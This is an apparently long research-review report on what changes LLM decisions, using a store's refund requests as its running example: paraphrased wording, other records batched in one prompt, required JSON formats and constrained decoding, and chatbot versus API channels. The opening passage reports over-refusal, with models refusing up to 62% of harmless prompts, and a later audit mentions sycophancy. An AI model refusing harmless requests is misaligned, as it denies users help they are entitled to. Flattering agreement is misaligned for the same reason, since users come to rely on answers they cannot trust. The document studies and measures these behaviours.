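Wording can also determine whether a model answers a harmless request. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested nine models on about 10,000 harmless prompts, made up of 2,000 originals and their paraphrases. Refusal rates ranged from 1.90% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B. OpenAI's o3 refused 8.15%.

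The study also reports a "confusion rate", which was 50.13% for Llama 2 13B and 0.40% for Qwen 3 8B. Each refused prompt is compared with the five most similar prompts that the model accepted, and given a score that combines differences in the tokens, in the probabilities the model assigns to them, and in how predictable the model finds each text. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose score reaches a chosen threshold. Because the accepted prompts may come from other originals, Llama's rate does not mean that half of its refusals contradicted its answers to a paraphrase. The paper doesn't give the share of the 2,000 originals for which the model accepted some versions and refused others, which would be more useful.

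Two other choices make the results hard to interpret. The researchers detected refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" and "can't", so a helpful answer that begins "Sorry to hear that" could count as a refusal. They also deliberately made some wordings milder or harsher and used a loose similarity filter, so not every pair asks for exactly the same thing.

Refusal rates can also differ between prose and structured input, so operators should measure them separately for each format they accept.

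## How other records in the same prompt change a decision

When a refund request arrives in row 14 of a table instead of as a typed message, the layout is different and the model also reads 24 other requests along with it. Experiments from 2026 show that these other requests can change the decision. The effect is large for records that are hard to judge and small for easy ones, and overall accuracy barely changes.

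### Why operators put many records in one prompt

In-prompt batches save the most when the instructions are long and the records are short. *PromptPack* (Koralewski, Barlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the advertising company Teads uses to label ads by topic, sentiment and similar features. Its instructions take about 8,500 tokens and a typical ad title has 12 words, so 94% of the input Teads paid for was repeated text. Putting 20 titles in each prompt cut the cost by 89%. Processing time fell less, from 71 to 28 seconds per 1,000 ads, because the model still had to write a separate answer for each ad.

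Researchers can also save money by labelling several texts in one prompt. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, calculate that labelling 100,000 texts on four questions takes 400,000 calls at one text and one question per call. Putting 25 texts and all four questions in each prompt reduces this to 4,000 calls and cuts the cost by over 80%.

### How one record can affect another

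In an in-prompt batch, the records come first and the verdicts follow, and each verdict can depend on everything before it. Xie and Alanwar write the probability of a full set of 25 verdicts as a product:

*P*(*y*₁, …, *y*₂₅ | *x*) = *P*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *P*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *P*(*y*₂₅ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*₂₄)

Here *x* is the text of all 25 records, and *y*₁₄ is the verdict on record 14. That verdict can depend on the 13 earlier verdicts and on the text of every record, including later ones.

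Xie and Alanwar call a model separable if its verdict on a record does not depend on which other records are in the prompt, what order they are in, or where the record appears among them. Anyone who batches records to save money relies on this property. Telling the model to judge each record separately does not guarantee it. Xie and Alanwar told the model in their grading prompt that each answer is graded on its own, but the grades still changed when the batch changed.

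### One student's answer in three batches

As noted in the first section, Qwen3-4B graded the same correct answer differently in different batches. The question was how an organism's optimum condition relates to its range of tolerance, and the student wrote "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance."

| How the model graded it | Grade | Model's probability for that grade |
|---|---|---|
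| Alone | Correct | 0.97 |
| Alone, with the item's label renamed | Correct | 1.00 |
| Random batch A, 14th of 25 | Partly correct | 1.00 |
| Batch A, with labels renamed | Partly correct | 1.00 |
| Batch A, with the instruction reworded | Partly correct | 1.00 |
| Random batch B, 15th of 25 | Partly correct | 0.85 |
| Random batch C, 8th of 25 | Correct | 1.00 |

The model's grades changed with the batch but not with trivial changes to the prompt. The model also assigned high confidence to grades that contradicted each other, so a school that sent only low-confidence grades to a teacher would have missed the error in batch A.

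### How often new neighbours change a decision

Xie and Alanwar measured this on three tasks with 2,000 items each. In the first, models rated social media comments for harm on a five-level scale, and a rating at or above the third level (insults or harassment aimed at a person) counted as flagging the comment. In the second, the models graded students' science answers as incorrect, partly correct or correct, and the decision was whether an answer was fully correct. In the third, they predicted the star rating of customer reviews from the text, and the decision was whether a review had at least four stars.

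Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged every item alone and in batches of 25, with the items divided at random three times. The models always picked the most probable token, so repeating an identical prompt could change a decision only through rounding. Running the same harm and grading prompts one at a time instead of in a server batch changed 0.5% to 2.1% of decisions. The study used a stricter baseline, the largest of the changes produced by that test, by renaming the items' labels and by rewording the instruction.

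| Model | Harm: new batches | Harm: baseline | Grading: new batches | Grading: baseline | Stars: new batches | Stars: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 4.6% | 12.9% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% | 6.2% | 11.7% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-4 | 13.0% | 4.4% | 10.7% | 4.2% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Granite | 15.7% | 5.9% | 21.7% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| GLM-4 | 16.2% | 6.5% | 15.6% | 8.0% | 2.9% | 1.3% |

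Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their harm and grading decisions, which was 4.2 to 9.1 percentage points above the baseline. Increasing a model's size seems to reduce the effect of trivial changes more than the effect of new neighbouring records. In an earlier test on harm, renaming labels changed 24.2% of decisions for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 1.1% for the 8-billion version, while batching changed 24.0% and 12.8%, respectively.

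Some models also flagged fewer comments in batches. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments when it received them one at a time and 31% in batches, and Granite's share fell from 59% to 43%. A platform that switched to batches to save money could therefore leave many more comments online without changing its policy.

Batching does little harm to star ratings. Replacing the other records in the prompt changed the predicted number of stars for 16% to 21% of reviews, but most of these changes were between adjacent ratings on the same side of the four-star cutoff. The task is also easy, and the models' ratings separated positive from negative reviews almost perfectly. Their AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 on the other two tasks. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

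An operator can't identify the risky records from the model's confidence alone. On harm and grading, decisions made with low confidence when an item was alone in the prompt flipped 14% to 38% of the time, but those made with high confidence still flipped 6% to 21% of the time. Smaller batches help only a little. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from those on single items, compared with 12% to 23% with fifty.

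### Order, slot and membership

A new random batch changes a record's position in the list (its slot), which other records share the prompt (the membership), and the order of those other records. Xie and Alanwar separated these changes by varying some and keeping the others fixed.

For Qwen3-4B on grading, two random batches gave different decisions on 13.5% of answers, averaged over all three comparisons. Shuffling the same 25 answers changed 12.0% of decisions, so the remaining 1.5 points come from membership, meaning which answers are in the batch. Replacing all of an answer's neighbours but keeping its position changed 12.2% of decisions, so position accounts for 1.3 points. Nearly all the rest comes from the order of the neighbours. Across the five models, order accounted for 62% to 80% of the changed decisions on harm and grading, and membership for at most 14%. A store that sorts its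 spreadsheet by surname instead of date could therefore change who gets a refund, even with the same 25 customers.

Membership matters somewhat more when the calculation uses the model's underlying scores instead of its decisions. In a later experiment, the model judged each batch in nine orders, and membership accounted for 11% to 22% of the variation. The measure that Xie and Alanwar had chosen in advance gave 22% to 44%, but they found that it overstated the effect by giving too much weight to the first slot. Decisions in that slot are more stable because the model has not yet written any other verdicts. Shuffling the neighbours changed 4.0% of decisions in the first slot and about 10% to 12% in the other slots tested.

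### Swapping the neighbours' text and verdicts

Xie and Alanwar tested whether the neighbours' text or the earlier verdicts cause the changes. They stopped the model just before it wrote its verdict on a chosen item, edited what came before, and checked whether the decision changed. The table gives the range across the five models on harm and grading.

| Edit | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts taken from another batch | 7–23% |
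| Neighbours' text taken from another batch | 9–26% |
| Both taken from another batch | 9–22% |
| The model's own earlier verdicts, shuffled | 5–19% |
| Earlier verdicts lowered by one level where possible | 8–54% |
| Earlier verdicts replaced by those the model gives the same neighbours alone | 2–12% |

The text and the verdicts both matter, and neither clearly matters more. Swapping both at once changed fewer decisions than the two separate swaps did in total, and often fewer than either one alone. A mismatch between text and verdicts apparently affects decisions by itself, so the separate swaps may overstate how much each contributes in normal use. Lowering earlier verdicts had a large effect, which also suggests that mistakes near the top of a table could lead to mistakes in later rows.

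### Why small shifts in scores flip many decisions

The threshold model mentioned in the first section explains why these effects are so large. It assumes that each record has a hidden score and that the decision depends on whether the score exceeds a threshold. Scores differ between records, and the score of a single record also shifts when its neighbours change. Let *D* be the share of the total variance that comes from these shifts. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is at the median, the flip rate between two random batches is

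flip rate = arccos(1 − *D*) / π ≈ √(2*D*) / π

When *D* is 1%, for example, this gives the flip rate of 4.5% quoted in the first section. The square root appears because new neighbours move scores by some typical distance, the square root of the variance, and flip the records within roughly that distance of the threshold. The number of such records grows in proportion to the distance, so halving the flips requires removing about three quarters of the variance. AUROC falls roughly in proportion to *D* itself, so a small loss of accuracy can accompany many flips.

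On harm and grading, *D* was between 6% and 24%. The model also predicted results that Xie and Alanwar had not used to fit it. When they compared six batches per item, 24.5% to 49.9% of items got at least one decision that differed from the others, and the predictions were off by 0.4 points on average. With fifteen batches, the model underestimated the share by 1.8 points, which suggests that neighbours affect some records more than others. The model is still accurate enough to estimate what a remedy such as voting can achieve.

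### Why accuracy studies find batching safe

Pipal and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about batching. They gave eight commercial models 3,962 tweets about content moderation, which human coders had labelled on four questions, including relevance and topic. Batches ranged from 1 to 1,000 tweets, and the 963,151 classifications cost about $152. With batches of up to 100, six of the eight models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy while saving over 80% of the cost. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.1 points at any batch size. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points with the largest batches, partly because many of their answers were unreadable.

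Both studies can be right. Pipal and colleagues counted correct labels, while Xie and Alanwar counted changed decisions, and changes for better and worse can cancel out. Their accuracy results are similar. In Xie and Alanwar's main experiment, new batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions, but AUROC on harm and grading changed by between −0.033 and +0.010. Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets once and ran each condition once, so their experiment can't show how many labels would change with different neighbours. They also used commercial models, which may be steadier than the small open ones. None of the experiments in this section used a current leading model.

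In another example, from Teads, labels produced with 20 titles per prompt predicted clicks about as well as before (an AUROC of 0.609, compared with 0.608), but the number of different labels rose from 156 to 249.

Which result matters depends on the purpose. Pipal and colleagues compare the error from batching with disagreement between human coders, which was 6% to 21% in their data. This standard is sensible for a researcher estimating what share of tweets discuss a topic, because opposite errors offset each other in the total. It suits refund decisions less well, because wrongly giving one customer a refund does not make up for wrongly denying another.

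Other records in the prompt can also improve a decision. Several models in the tweet study identified topics more accurately in larger batches, possibly because the other tweets showed where one category ends and the next begins. Xie and Alanwar likewise do not assume that a model's verdict is correct when it judges an item alone. When that verdict differed from the majority verdict of fifteen batches, the majority verdict matched the human label more often than not in four of ten combinations of model and task.

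### Screening studies for literature reviews

Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, compared the decisions language models made about each study when they saw it alone and in a batch of 20. The models decided from a title and abstract whether the study belonged in a literature review, a task that research teams already give them. The experiment covered five reviews with 6,642 candidate studies. Depending on the review, batching changed 5.6% to 26.7% of decisions by Llama-3.3-70B and 1.3% to 14.0% by GPT-5-mini.

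In one review with 2,048 candidates, batching improved Llama's overall F2 score from 0.37 to 0.46. F2 gives more weight to finding relevant studies than to leaving out irrelevant ones. In batches, the model found 29 relevant studies that it had missed before, but 85 other decisions got worse, as it missed 13 relevant studies that it had found before and let in 72 more irrelevant ones. A team that mainly worries about missing studies might accept that trade-off, but the score doesn't show it.

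Whether batching made Llama include more or fewer studies depended on how many were relevant. In the four reviews where at most 17.4% were relevant, its inclusion rate rose by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the one review where 53% were relevant, the rate fell by 25.3 points. Hida and colleagues suggest that a model may move towards including a moderate share of studies when it screens 20 at once. GPT-5-mini also included fewer studies in the balanced review but showed no clear pattern in the others, and one balanced review is too few to establish a rule. If the tendency is real, a refund request could be decided differently in a table of mostly weak claims than in one of mostly strong claims.

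Hida and colleagues did not repeat identical prompts, so their flip rates include the ordinary variation between runs of the same prompt. This variation was probably small for Llama, because adding a sentence about the expected share of relevant studies to the batch prompts changed none of its 6,642 decisions. The same sentence changed up to 9.3% of GPT-5-mini's decisions. The paper reports a temperature of 0 for both models, but Pipal and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini runs only at a temperature of 1, so random sampling may explain some of its flips.

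### Models that keep questions apart

Some models are built to answer several questions in one request without letting them interact. Feng (2026), in *JevBench*, tested 21 openly released models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no. Each request contained one text, for example a customer's email, and several questions about it. Five metamorphic relations required a question to get the same answer in the following situations:

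- alone
- with the questions in reverse order
- with other questions beside it
- in groups of 2, 5 and 10
- twice in the same request

Nineteen models passed every test, meaning that their probabilities never moved by more than 0.05. These models process each question independently, so the other questions can't affect its answer. The other two models failed because they don't process questions independently. OpenThai-SystemOne joins all the questions into one sequence, so each answer can depend on the questions before it. It failed 87.5% of the tests that reversed the order, but adding questions at the end changed nothing. Bespoke-Nimble-9B includes the full list of questions in every prompt, so each answer can depend on all of them. It failed 95.8% of the tests that reversed the order. When the same question appeared twice in one request, however, both copies got the same answer because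 their prompts were almost identical.

Feng varied the questions about one text but not the other records in a batch. A model that answers each question about a shared text separately can still mix up the records in that text, as Xie and Alanwar found with Jev 1.13, a closed model of this kind. On two sets of Chinese comments, putting 16 comments in a request instead of one changed 9.2% and 10.7% of decisions. Rerunning the same batches changed only 1.7% and 1.5%. A store that uses such a model should therefore send each refund request as a separate text.

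### What voting leaves behind

A common remedy is to run the same batch several times in different orders and take the majority decision for each record. Xie and Alanwar tested this by dividing the items at random in two different ways and judging each division in nine orders. Taking the majority over three orders left 71% to 76% of the flips between the two divisions, five orders left 60% to 69%, and nine left 52% to 60%. For Granite on grading, using nine orders reduced the flip rate from 21.9% to 12.4% but took nine times as many runs.

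Voting works slowly for two reasons. If *V* is the variance in a record's score that comes from membership, and *W* is the variance from order and slot together, then averaging the score over *m* orders leaves a variance of

*V* + *W* / *m*

Running the records in more orders shrinks the second term but not the first, because the same 25 records stay together every time. The flip rate also falls only with the square root of the variance. A majority vote does slightly worse than an average because it ignores how close each score was to the threshold. Under the threshold model, 4.5% to 8.9% of decisions would still flip no matter how many orders were used.

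Voting over different random batches also averages out the effect of which records share a batch, but it settles on the model's usual decision in a batch, which may differ from its decision on the record alone. One batch disagreed with the decision on the record alone in 16.0% of cases on average, and the majority of fifteen batches still disagreed in 12.6%. Adjusting the threshold so that batches gave as many positive decisions as records judged alone reduced this to 10.4%, so most of the disagreement concerned particular records rather than a general shift towards leniency or strictness.

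In the tests at Teads, voting over three orders reduced the savings from 89% to 67.1%, and voting over five reduced them to 45.1%. Voting did not consistently improve accuracy for three of the four models.

Changes to the prompt have not solved the problem either. Koralewski and colleagues wrap each ad in XML tags to separate it from the others, but a plain numbered list predicted clicks just as well without voting, and they did not check whether an ad's labels changed with its neighbours. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) examines models that score several documents in one prompt. When the order changed, five models with nearly equal ranking quality kept sets of documents that overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 means identical. None of the prompt changes the paper tested resolved this, but extra training that penalised a model for scoring the same document differently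 in different orders reduced it without lowering ranking quality. That training targets order, so decisions may still depend on which other records are in the prompt.

### One record per prompt with cached instructions

Xie and Alanwar recommend putting ambiguous records in separate prompts and using prefix caching to offset most of the added cost. With caching, the provider charges less for instructions it has already processed. Suppose the store's instructions take *S* = 2,000 tokens and each refund request takes *L* = 60. Suppose also that cached tokens cost a fraction *c* = 0.1 of the normal price and a batch holds *k* = 25 requests.

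| Method | Input cost per request | In full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One request per prompt, no cache | *S* + *L* | 2,060 |
| One request per prompt, cached | *cS* + *L* | 260 |
| 25 requests per prompt, no cache | *S*/*k* + *L* | 140 |
| 25 requests per prompt, cached | *cS*/*k* + *L* | 68 |

Caching alone removes most of the cost of separate prompts. Voting over five orders of a cached batch would come to 340 tokens per request, compared with 260 for a separate prompt, and would still leave most of the flips. These figures exclude output tokens and the one-time cost of filling the cache. At Teads, batches of 20 still cost 52% to 57% less than single ads with cached instructions.

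To use the cache, the store has to put all the shared text before the customer's request. Anthropic and OpenAI cache this text only if it reaches a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model. Caching and server batches still cause rounding differences when each request has its own prompt, but in these experiments those differences were far smaller than the effect of neighbouring records.

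An operator that runs its own model can also restrict the model's attention so that each record and its verdict can draw only on the shared instructions and that record. The verdict must not depend on the record's label or position number either.

Batching easy records in one prompt may still be sensible. An operator can check by running a sample of records individually and in two random batches, with renamed labels as a baseline, and comparing the decisions. The sample should include plenty of close cases.

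## How the required answer format changes the answer

A customer who types a refund request usually gets a reply in prose, while a program that submits a form needs a reply it can parse, such as `{"decision": "DENY"}`. A store that compares decisions on messages and forms may therefore be changing both the request format and the answer format, and either could cause a difference. Some experiments find that requiring an answer format lowers accuracy by tens of percentage points, while others find no loss. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the tasks, the models, how much the model can reason before answering, and how programs parse the answers.

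### Asking for JSON, JSON mode and constrained decoding

An operator who wants JSON can get it in three ways:

- Ask for it in the prompt. The model usually complies, but it may add a greeting or leave out a bracket.
- Turn on the provider's JSON mode, which ensures valid JSON but not particular fields. The model could return `{"result": "refused"}` to a program that looks for `decision`.
- Use constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break a schema, meaning a list of the required fields and the values they can take.

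Constrained decoding works on the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token. The software sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and divides the others by their total, *Z*, so that they add up to 1 again:

*P*′(token) = *P*(token) / *Z*

Suppose that, when deciding on the three-hour customer, the model gives "APPROVE" a probability of 45%, "DENY" 35%, and everything else, such as asking for a receipt, 20%. If the schema permits only the first two, their combined probability, *Z*, is 0.8, and dividing each by *Z* gives 56% and 44%. Approval is still more likely, but the model can no longer ask for a receipt.

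A schema can also carry instructions, because each field can have a description that the model reads. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, had models sort 48 short workplace messages into four categories with made-up names. When the system prompt defined the categories correctly but the schema mixed up the definitions, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.5% to 7.1%. The accuracy of GPT-5.5 without hidden reasoning fell from 100% to 73.3%, and GPT-4.1 lost only 2.9 points. If the schema of the store's form service still describes last year's refund policy, that alone could cause a request sent by form to get a different decision than the same request sent as a message.

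### Deciding before giving reasons

A program can read either of these replies equally well:

```
{"reason": "...", "decision": "..."}
{"decision": "...", "reason": "..."}
```

But a model writes from left to right. With the first schema, it can compare three hours of play with the two-hour limit, consider the missing co-op mode, and base its decision on what it has written. With the second, it has to choose before writing any of this, so it can only use the reason to justify a choice it has already made. Some models reason in hidden text before they reply, which makes the order less important.

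*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the debate about structured output by reporting that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a set format. Part of the cause was the order of the fields. In a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, every reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better, perhaps because it limits the answers a model can give.

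Lin tested adding a required reasoning field before the category. Accuracy rose by 15 to 24 percentage points for the models that had room to improve. GPT-4.1, for example, went from 77.1% to 97.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 81.7% to 99.2% with hidden reasoning turned on, so the field can still help when a model uses hidden reasoning.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested models on 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition maths benchmark. GPT-4o solved 59% when the JSON had a field for reasoning and 17% when it had only a field for the answer. Three other models lost less than 5 percentage points without the reasoning field, so the effect depends heavily on the model. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% in free text and 51% in JSON mode, but only 10% when it had to reply by calling a function, because it wrote only the function's inputs, without any working.

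Models sometimes make fewer errors when they answer before giving reasons. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a small system that picks the one true statement about an image. Putting the answer first reduced its error score from 0.142 to 0.082, perhaps because the reasoning could no longer lead the model to choose a wrong statement. In a version built on another model, 3.2% of the replies that began with reasons ended before giving an answer.

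### Hard problems and long schemas

Fan's main experiment used a much longer schema, with fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step and a check of that step, and the final answer.

| Model | Free text | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 34.3% |

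The same schema changed accuracy by at most 4 points on school-level maths problems. On hard problems, the extra content the schema required explains only part of the loss in accuracy. When Fan asked for the same content in prose, Haiku scored 80.7% and GPT-4o-mini scored 53.7%.

Fan argues that keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and fields competes with solving the problem, which hurts models that have little capacity to spare. But Haiku lost accuracy mainly because replies were limited to 2,048 tokens. Of its JSON replies, 49% reached that limit, and nearly all of those were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its accuracy rose to 84.0%, only 4.7 points below free text. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, so its loss of 28 points must have another cause.

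Sonnet's result is less reliable than it looks. In a separate test of schemas of different lengths, the model scored 93% with the long schema, but only 60% and 63% in two later runs. Its scores with free text and shorter schemas stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service. If that is right, a schema that worked well in testing can start to cause errors even if the operator changes nothing.

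*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. All six open models did worse on average when they had to use one of these formats. Asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it with constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6. Three of the four closed models did no worse on average when the prompt only asked for a format, including Haiku 4.5, which had the largest drop in Fan's experiment. Fan's long schema and token limit probably explain the conflict, since Haiku also did no worse in that experiment when the schema was short.

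These averages hide many changes in individual answers. When the prompt asked for a format, the open models gave wrong answers to 24.1% of the questions they had answered correctly in free text. They had answered about 62% of all questions correctly in free text, so these changes alone would have lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so many other answers must have gone from wrong to right. Some of the changes in both directions are probably ordinary variation between runs.

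Letting the model reason freely and converting its answer to JSON afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy in both studies. In Fan's test, this raised Haiku's accuracy from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%. If the conversion takes a second call to a model, it adds cost and another chance for the decision to change.

### When enforcing a format helps

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that most of the harm blamed on blocking tokens comes from unfair comparisons. They prove that blocking can't make the correct answer less likely if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same and the schema permits that answer. In the formula above, *Z* is never more than 1, so dividing by it can't lower the probability of a permitted token. The proof doesn't apply to the refund example if the right response was to ask for a receipt,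 because the schema doesn't permit that response. The store can fix this by adding a third permitted value, such as `NEEDS_INFO`.

The experiments with eleven open models mostly agree with the proof. Llama3-8B joined the last letters of four names correctly 53.6% of the time when it reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON. Forcing the answer to be exactly four letters raised this to 71.0%. When the model had to reason inside a JSON field, it scored only 2.0%, although the reasoning still came before the answer. A weak model can therefore do much worse when it reasons in a JSON field than when it reasons in free text.

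Enforcing the answer format made almost no difference in simple classification. When Nguyen and colleagues restricted four small models to the labels "Positive" and "Negative" for film reviews, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcing a format can reduce accuracy more than requesting it. Asking three models for JSON changed their accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing the format through constrained decoding lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. This is consistent with the proof, which assumes the reasoning stays fixed, because a constraint applied from the first token can also change the reasoning. An operator should compare enforced and unenforced replies on the model it plans to use.

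### Answers that a program can't read

The largest gain in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues came from making answers readable to the parsing program. On school-level maths problems, Gemma2-9B scored 0% when the prompt asked for JSON and 86.7% with constrained decoding. Without constrained decoding, the program could read only 0.2% of the replies. Some models put valid JSON inside a Markdown code block or after a page of free text, and the program rejected these replies. A more tolerant program would have recovered many of these answers without changing the model's output.

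Tam and colleagues concluded that unreadable answers were not the main cause of the accuracy losses they found. For Llama-3-8B on the letters task, only 0.148% of JSON replies were unreadable, but accuracy was 38 points lower than with free text. But in another test, having a model repair unreadable replies raised one maths score by 44.8 points, so the cause has to be checked for each model and task.

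Decisions can also be lost when models answer in free text. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) studies models that judge other models' answers. A program could not read about 24% of one judge's free-text verdicts but could read almost all of the other's. The researchers switched to a schema that puts the explanation before the verdict.

The answer format also matters when a model extracts facts instead of making a decision. *Format Matters* (Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on picking out details such as names from text and returning them as JSON, XML or simple key-value pairs. Changing the format shifted F1 scores by 2 to 46 points, depending on the model and dataset. If a store uses a model to turn messages into canonical records, the output format could therefore affect what those records contain before the refund model receives them.

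### Choices without a right answer

When several answers are acceptable, the required format can change which one a model picks, an effect that accuracy tests can't measure. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) tested 44 models on free choices such as "Name a tree", using 31 prompts and several answer formats. Asking for JSON or XML made the models' answers more alike. YAML and CSV had no significant effect on average, and square brackets around the answer made the choices more varied. When asked to "Pick a word", the models answered "serendipity" 41% of the time in plain text and 64% of the time in JSON.

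Parikh also found 144 cases in which a model regularly gave an unusual answer in plain text. Parikh asked each question 20 times in each format, and JSON significantly changed the answers in 53% of these cases. JSON could also introduce new regular answers. For example, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in plain text but always did in JSON. Enforcing the JSON schema through constrained decoding had almost no effect beyond that of asking for it, so constrained decoding was not the cause.

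A refund policy leaves a model much less freedom than a request to name a colour, but it still leaves some in close cases. In clear cases, the format seems less likely to change the decision. *The Paradox of Robustness* reports an experiment with 5,760 planned responses, in which eight models made decisions such as whether to deny a loan to an applicant whose credit score was below the minimum. The experiment compared a schema with four fields to one with only the decision and the rules cited. How far an emotional story moved approval rates differed by 0.8 percentage points between the two schemas, which was not significant. A second experiment of the same size compared JSON with free text and found a difference of 0.2 points.

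These results are reassuring about emotional stories, but neither comparison measures how many individual decisions changed with the answer format. The cases also had clear answers under the rules. The program extracted a decision from every free-text reply but from only 96.0% of the JSON attempts, and this 4.0-point gap is larger than either difference in the story's effect.

### Separating the two effects

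A store can find out which format is responsible by testing every combination of request and reply:

| | Free-text reply | JSON reply |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A | B |
| Form fields | C | D |

Comparing A with D, the two combinations that customers and programs normally use, changes both formats at once. The other comparisons change one at a time. Suppose the store runs 100 requests in all four combinations with a model that always repeats its own decisions:

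| Comparison | What changes | Different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | Request and reply | 9 |
| A and C | Request, with free-text replies | 3 |
| B and D | Request, with JSON replies | 4 |
| A and B | Reply, for messages | 7 |
| C and D | Reply, for form fields | 8 |

A store that compared only A with D might blame the form for all 9 differences, although the reply format has the larger effect. Changing the reply format (A to B) changes 7 decisions, and then switching to the form (B to D) changes 4. These add up to 11 rather than 9 because one request changes both times and ends with its original decision. If the form changed far more decisions with JSON replies (B to D) than without them (A to C), it would mainly be a problem in combination with JSON.

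With a real model, the store has to run each combination at least twice and subtract the rates at which decisions flip between identical runs. The free-text and JSON instructions should ask for the same content in the same order, with the reason before the decision. The token limit should leave enough space for both. An unreadable reply should count as a separate outcome, because dropping it would leave different requests in each combination.

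If the store can use JSON replies everywhere, it needs only B and D to test the effect of the request format. A program can still write chat customers a normal message from the decision and reason in the JSON.

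## How the chat interface, the API and batch jobs differ

A store clerk can paste a refund request into ChatGPT, and the store's program can send the same words to OpenAI's API under the same model name. The two decisions may differ because a chatbot combines a model with other software that the provider controls. Audits have found differences in accuracy, refusals and tone between chatbots and APIs, but these differences vary in size and direction, and outsiders can rarely tell what causes them. Batch jobs also go through the API, and hardly anyone has measured whether they change decisions.

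### What a provider adds to the model

The table below draws on a list of such components in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026).

| Component | In a chatbot | In an API call | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The provider's own, usually hidden | Empty unless the developer writes one | Public copies, which may be incomplete or out of date |
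| Memory | Earlier chats and the user's custom instructions | Only what the developer sends | Whether the visible switches are off |
| Tools | May start automatically, such as web search | Only those the developer turns on | Often a link or label in the reply |
| Routing | May depend on the account, plan or topic | The developer names a model | The model's name, but not its exact version |
| Settings | The provider's defaults for sampling and reasoning | The developer can change some | Only the settings that the API exposes |
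| Filters | May block or replace text | May also apply | Only the final reply |

Any of these could change the decision for the customer who played for three hours. A system prompt might specify an encouraging tone, or the chatbot's memory might include the clerk's comment that the store is too generous. A web search might return Steam's real policy, which the model could apply instead of the store's.

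Routing can depend on details the user would not expect to matter. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT with health-specific training. The researchers selected it by hand for 50 patient questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight were all about someone else's health.

Memory makes comparisons especially hard. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026), 15 people filled in psychological questionnaires and then gave the same ones to the chatbots they regularly used. The chatbots' scores correlated with their users'. This doesn't prove that memory caused the match, since most people and most models may score high on the same scales. Still, memory could explain part of any difference an auditor finds between answers from personal accounts and answers from the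 API.

### Nine benchmarks through both channels

Wang and colleagues ran the largest of these audits between March and May 2026. They sent identical benchmark prompts to seven systems through both the website and the API, five times each. Six benchmarks tested general skills such as maths and common sense, and the others tested social bias, specialist knowledge and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). The team turned off memory and, where possible, tools. They sent each prompt to both channels within seconds, so that a system was unlikely to be updated in between.

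Every system was less accurate through its website, by 3.4 percentage points on average. The websites were also less consistent. In this table, a flip is a change in an answer from right to wrong, or wrong to right, between two runs in the same channel.

| System | Accuracy lost on the website | Repeat flip rate, API | Repeat flip rate, website |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 points | 3.5% | 9.1% |
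| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 points | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 points | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 points | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 points | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 points | 5.0% | 8.8% |
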